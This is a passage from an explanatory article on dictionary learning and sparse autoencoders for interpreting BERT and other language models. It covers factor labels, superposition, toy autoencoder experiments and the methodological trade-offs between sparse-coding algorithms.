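They conclude that the factor is better than both taggers, but its 0.2-point lead over fine-tuned BERT is too small to mean much. The comparison also favours the factor, since its classifier learned a cutoff for this one word while the taggers have to handle every word. Still, a single coefficient from a dictionary learned without labels separates the verb from the other uses almost perfectly.

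The test checks grammar, not meaning. Yun and colleagues give the sense of the factor as "leaving, exiting", but its strongest examples at layer 4 also include "left everything to his son" and "had left thousands unemployed", where "left" is a verb with other senses.

Other labels in the appendix fit their examples less closely. One factor is labelled as "park" in the sense of a person's name, but its top 15 examples include Linkin Park, the Central Park Zoo and some theme park guests. Another is labelled as "light" in the sense of what makes objects visible. Its examples include a light-brown car, which the published version of the paper calls a rare exception, but also a light-industrial building and several people portrayed in a sympathetic or unflattering light. Both factors seem to respond to the word more than to the sense. An early factor can also respond to several related words.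 The top examples for one labelled "plants" contain trees, orchards, hedgerows and grass.

### Constructions

Yun and colleagues checked ten factors that peak in later layers. For each factor, they read the 200 strongest examples at each of four layers and counted how many fitted the pattern they had identified. The table shows six of the ten factors.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
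|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Sports season, such as "2001–02" | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| US place in the form "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

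Few linguists would have built a probe for unit conversion, so this factor shows what a search without labels can find. Its zeros at layers 4 and 6 don't mean that it is inactive there. At layer 4, it responds to numbers and names in brackets, such as football scorers and the actors in a film. Yun and colleagues interpret this as a pattern that develops from its parts. The network may also use one direction for different things at different layers, which a dictionary shared by all layers could not separate.

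The percentages are based on fewer than 200 independent passages, because the snippets overlap. Of the 15 examples listed for a factor about renewing something, five repeat a passage already on the list.

A high percentage also doesn't show that a label is narrow enough. The appendix labels one factor "past tense", and nearly all of its 15 examples contain a past-tense verb. But all 15 come from sentences in which a critic, a rating body or a publisher ranks, describes or releases something, as in "Rolling Stone ranked". A label drawn only from the strongest examples can easily miss such a restriction.

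### Editing the sentence

Yun and colleagues labelled factor 35 "consecutive adjectives". Its strongest example described an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". For this one factor, besides reading examples, they changed the sentence in several ways and measured the factor's coefficient at layer 8.

| Text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 9.5 |
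| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives ("heartbroken", "boring") | 8.2 |
| New sentence calling a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| "Exhilarating", "ecstatic" and "fun" removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural", "electronic") | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives replaced by an unknown-word token | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues take these numbers to confirm that the coefficient rises as a text gets closer to the pattern. That is broadly right, but their label doesn't quite fit the order of the rows. Using neutral adjectives keeps the list intact but lowers the coefficient to 6.2, while shortening the list lowers it only to 7.8. The factor therefore seems to respond to the emotional language of reviews as well as to lists of adjectives. Edits like these are more informative than top examples because they can contradict a label.

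### Repetition and other long patterns

Some factors depend on text spread over a whole passage. The importance curves of these factors look like those for constructions, so Yun and colleagues had to sort the two groups by reading examples. To see which words mattered, they used LIME, a general method for explaining the output of a model:

1. Make many copies of the passage, each with random words replaced by the unknown-word token.
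2. Run each copy through BERT and FISTA, and record the factor's coefficient.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the coefficient from which words are present, giving more weight to copies close to the original.

A word gets a large weight if the coefficient tends to fall when the word is missing.

The most abstract factor they describe, number 297, responds to repetition at layer 10. One of its strongest examples contains the phrase "can't get you out of my head" twice, and another, otherwise unrelated, repeats a phrase about airline passengers three times. Another factor responds to the opening of a biography, with large weights on the person's name, date of birth, relatives and career.

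It is unclear how typical these factors are. Yun and colleagues chose them by hand, acknowledged the risk of cherry-picking, and published a website where readers could view others. They tested only the word "left" against labelled data. They also changed only the text, never a coefficient inside the network, so their results show what activates a factor but not whether BERT uses it.

### Superposition and compressed sensing

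Researchers next asked why single neurons are so hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

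In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network that needs more features than it has neurons can give each feature its own direction across many neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many features. They showed that small networks learn to do this when the features are sparse in the training data. Templeton and colleagues trace the idea back to earlier work by Arora and colleagues on word senses and to an essay by Gabriel Goh.

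A small example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, and each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). If the network stores one feature and always reads the other as 0, its average squared error is p. It can instead store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, add them, and read them back with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). This is exact unless both are present, in which case they cancel and the network reads both as 0. The average squared error is therefore 2p². For p = 0.5 the two schemes are equally good. For p = 0.05, sharing the dimension lowers the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

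In higher dimensions, the same idea gives the sparse linear model x = Dα. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2024) notes that compressed sensing and dictionary learning both use this model. The theorems of compressed sensing explain how a short vector can hold so many features without losing them, but they assume that D is known, and someone studying a network has to learn it.

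Bricken and colleagues tried the more direct remedy of training networks without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, even in models where only one neuron could be active at a time. To explain this, they consider a neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. They concluded that changing the network would not be enough and that the features had to be extracted after training.

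### Sparse autoencoders on toy data

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, took up this suggestion in late 2022. They trained sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. They also looked for a way to judge success without knowing the features, and settled on comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They matched each atom in the smaller dictionary to the most similar atom in the larger one, then averaged the cosine similarities. On their artificial data, a high average indicated that the autoencoders had found the correct features.

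*Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* applies the same measure to a real but tiny language model with six layers and a 32-dimensional residual stream. At the second layer, autoencoders with smaller dictionaries found similar atoms even when the number of atoms varied. This is encouraging, but dictionaries of different sizes, like those from repeated training runs, can contain the same wrong atoms.

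### A comparison with older methods

In the summer of 2023, researchers building on the Conjecture work compared several kinds of direction in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They called their method sparse coding, although they computed the codes with an autoencoder rather than a search.

To score a direction, they showed GPT-4 five text fragments that activated it strongly and asked for a short explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activation on each token of ten other fragments, five that activated the direction strongly and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. One atom scored 0.38 with the explanation that it responds to dollar signs. It was also active on "£" and "€", so a broader explanation would probably have scored higher.

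In one of the model's MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary neurons between attention layers), the autoencoder's atoms scored higher than single neurons, random directions, and the directions found by PCA and ICA. The PCA and ICA directions scored no higher than single neurons, although the first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components were easy to interpret.

An autoencoder may have an unfair advantage here because its bias and ReLU set weak activations to zero. When the researchers removed the bias, the atoms still scored higher than neurons and random directions. They also gave neurons and random directions a similar bias and ReLU, which hardly improved their scores. So the atoms' directions themselves were better, at least on this measure.

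The dictionary had 2,048 atoms for 2,048 neurons, so it wasn't overcomplete. Its lead over ICA therefore can't come from having more atoms, and the result doesn't test whether the layer has more features than neurons. Liu and Han's later results, with more carefully prepared activations, suggest that ICA can do better than it did here.

On the residual stream, the atoms scored no higher than single coordinates when the score combined strongly activating and random fragments, but they beat every alternative when the researchers scored the two kinds of fragment separately. The results can differ because a correlation across fragments can come entirely from differences between them. Suppose a direction has activations of 9, 11, 9 and 11 in one fragment and 0 throughout another, and the explanation predicts 10 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second. The correlation between predicted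 and actual activations is 0.99, yet the explanation accounts for none of the variation within the first fragment. Some coordinates of the residual stream behave this way. For example, some stay high throughout text that is mostly numbers.

The researchers therefore considered the combined score misleading. Their argument is sound, but they made it after seeing the result, and they scored only 40 to 150 directions of each kind.

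### Why an autoencoder?

Bricken and colleagues also tried several classical algorithms before choosing a sparse autoencoder. They report that the standard methods had "significant issues with overfitting". They preferred an autoencoder because it scaled better and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features the network itself can't access.

Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations because atoms seemed to become sharper and easier to interpret with more data. Yun and colleagues had taken two days to train on 40 million vectors. At that speed, 8 billion would have taken 400 days on their graphics card. A company has many faster machines, but searching for each vector's sparse code still takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder. DB-KSVD has since made K-SVD much faster, which weakens this argument for using an encoder.

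They support the worry about access with a computational argument. Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, and the network certainly isn't doing it. An autoencoder's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at reading features.

The argument from NP-hardness is limited because it concerns the worst case. FISTA and matching pursuit don't solve NP-hard problems either, but they recover typical sparse codes well. The comparison with an MLP layer is more convincing, but a transformer with many layers can read a feature in several steps, so a one-step encoder may miss features that the network uses. The amortisation gap measures a related loss. The worry is also mainly about the codes, so a researcher can still learn atoms with a strong algorithm and then test whether the network responds to them.

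Bricken and colleagues planned for a separate test of their interpretations, a kind of evidence that the BERT study lacked. Training uses only the activations and ignores an atom's effect on the model's output, so the output can be used to check whether an interpretation is right.

### What changed and what stayed

The table compares the two approaches.

| | Yun and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
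|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT base, 12 layers | Transformer with one layer |
| Data | Vectors from different layers, d = 768 | Activations of MLP neurons, d = 512 |
| Number of data points | 40 million | 8 billion |
| Number of atoms | Not stated | 512 to 131,072 |
| Finding the code | Up to 1,000 steps of FISTA | One linear map and a ReLU |
| Learning the atoms | Alternates with the search for codes | Gradient descent, together with the encoder |

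The model of the data is the same in both columns, except that the autoencoder adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. An activation is still a sum of a few atoms with non-negative coefficients, and an L1 penalty still makes the code sparse. Bricken and colleagues also periodically reset the encoder weights of unused atoms to match data points that the autoencoder represents badly, much as Aharon and colleagues had replaced rarely used atoms in K-SVD.

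Templeton and colleagues kept the L1 penalty, which shrinks coefficients, though they believe this shrinkage significantly harms their autoencoders. They also tried a penalty based on the tanh function. It improved the metrics they use to judge a dictionary but made the atoms harder to interpret, and they don't know why. Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single metric that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

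Dictionary learning on a language model uses the activity of neurons as its data, whereas Olshausen and Field used images as data and treated the activity of neurons as the sparse code. In a language model, the sparse code describes features that no single neuron represents.

Sparse autoencoders dropped both the search for a sparse code for each input and the single dictionary shared by all layers. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on one layer in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They suspect that many features are spread over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a dictionary for one layer can capture what those layers contributed, but it misses whatever later layers add. The unit-conversion factor in BERT, which takes shape between layers 6 and 10, may be one of these cross-layer features.
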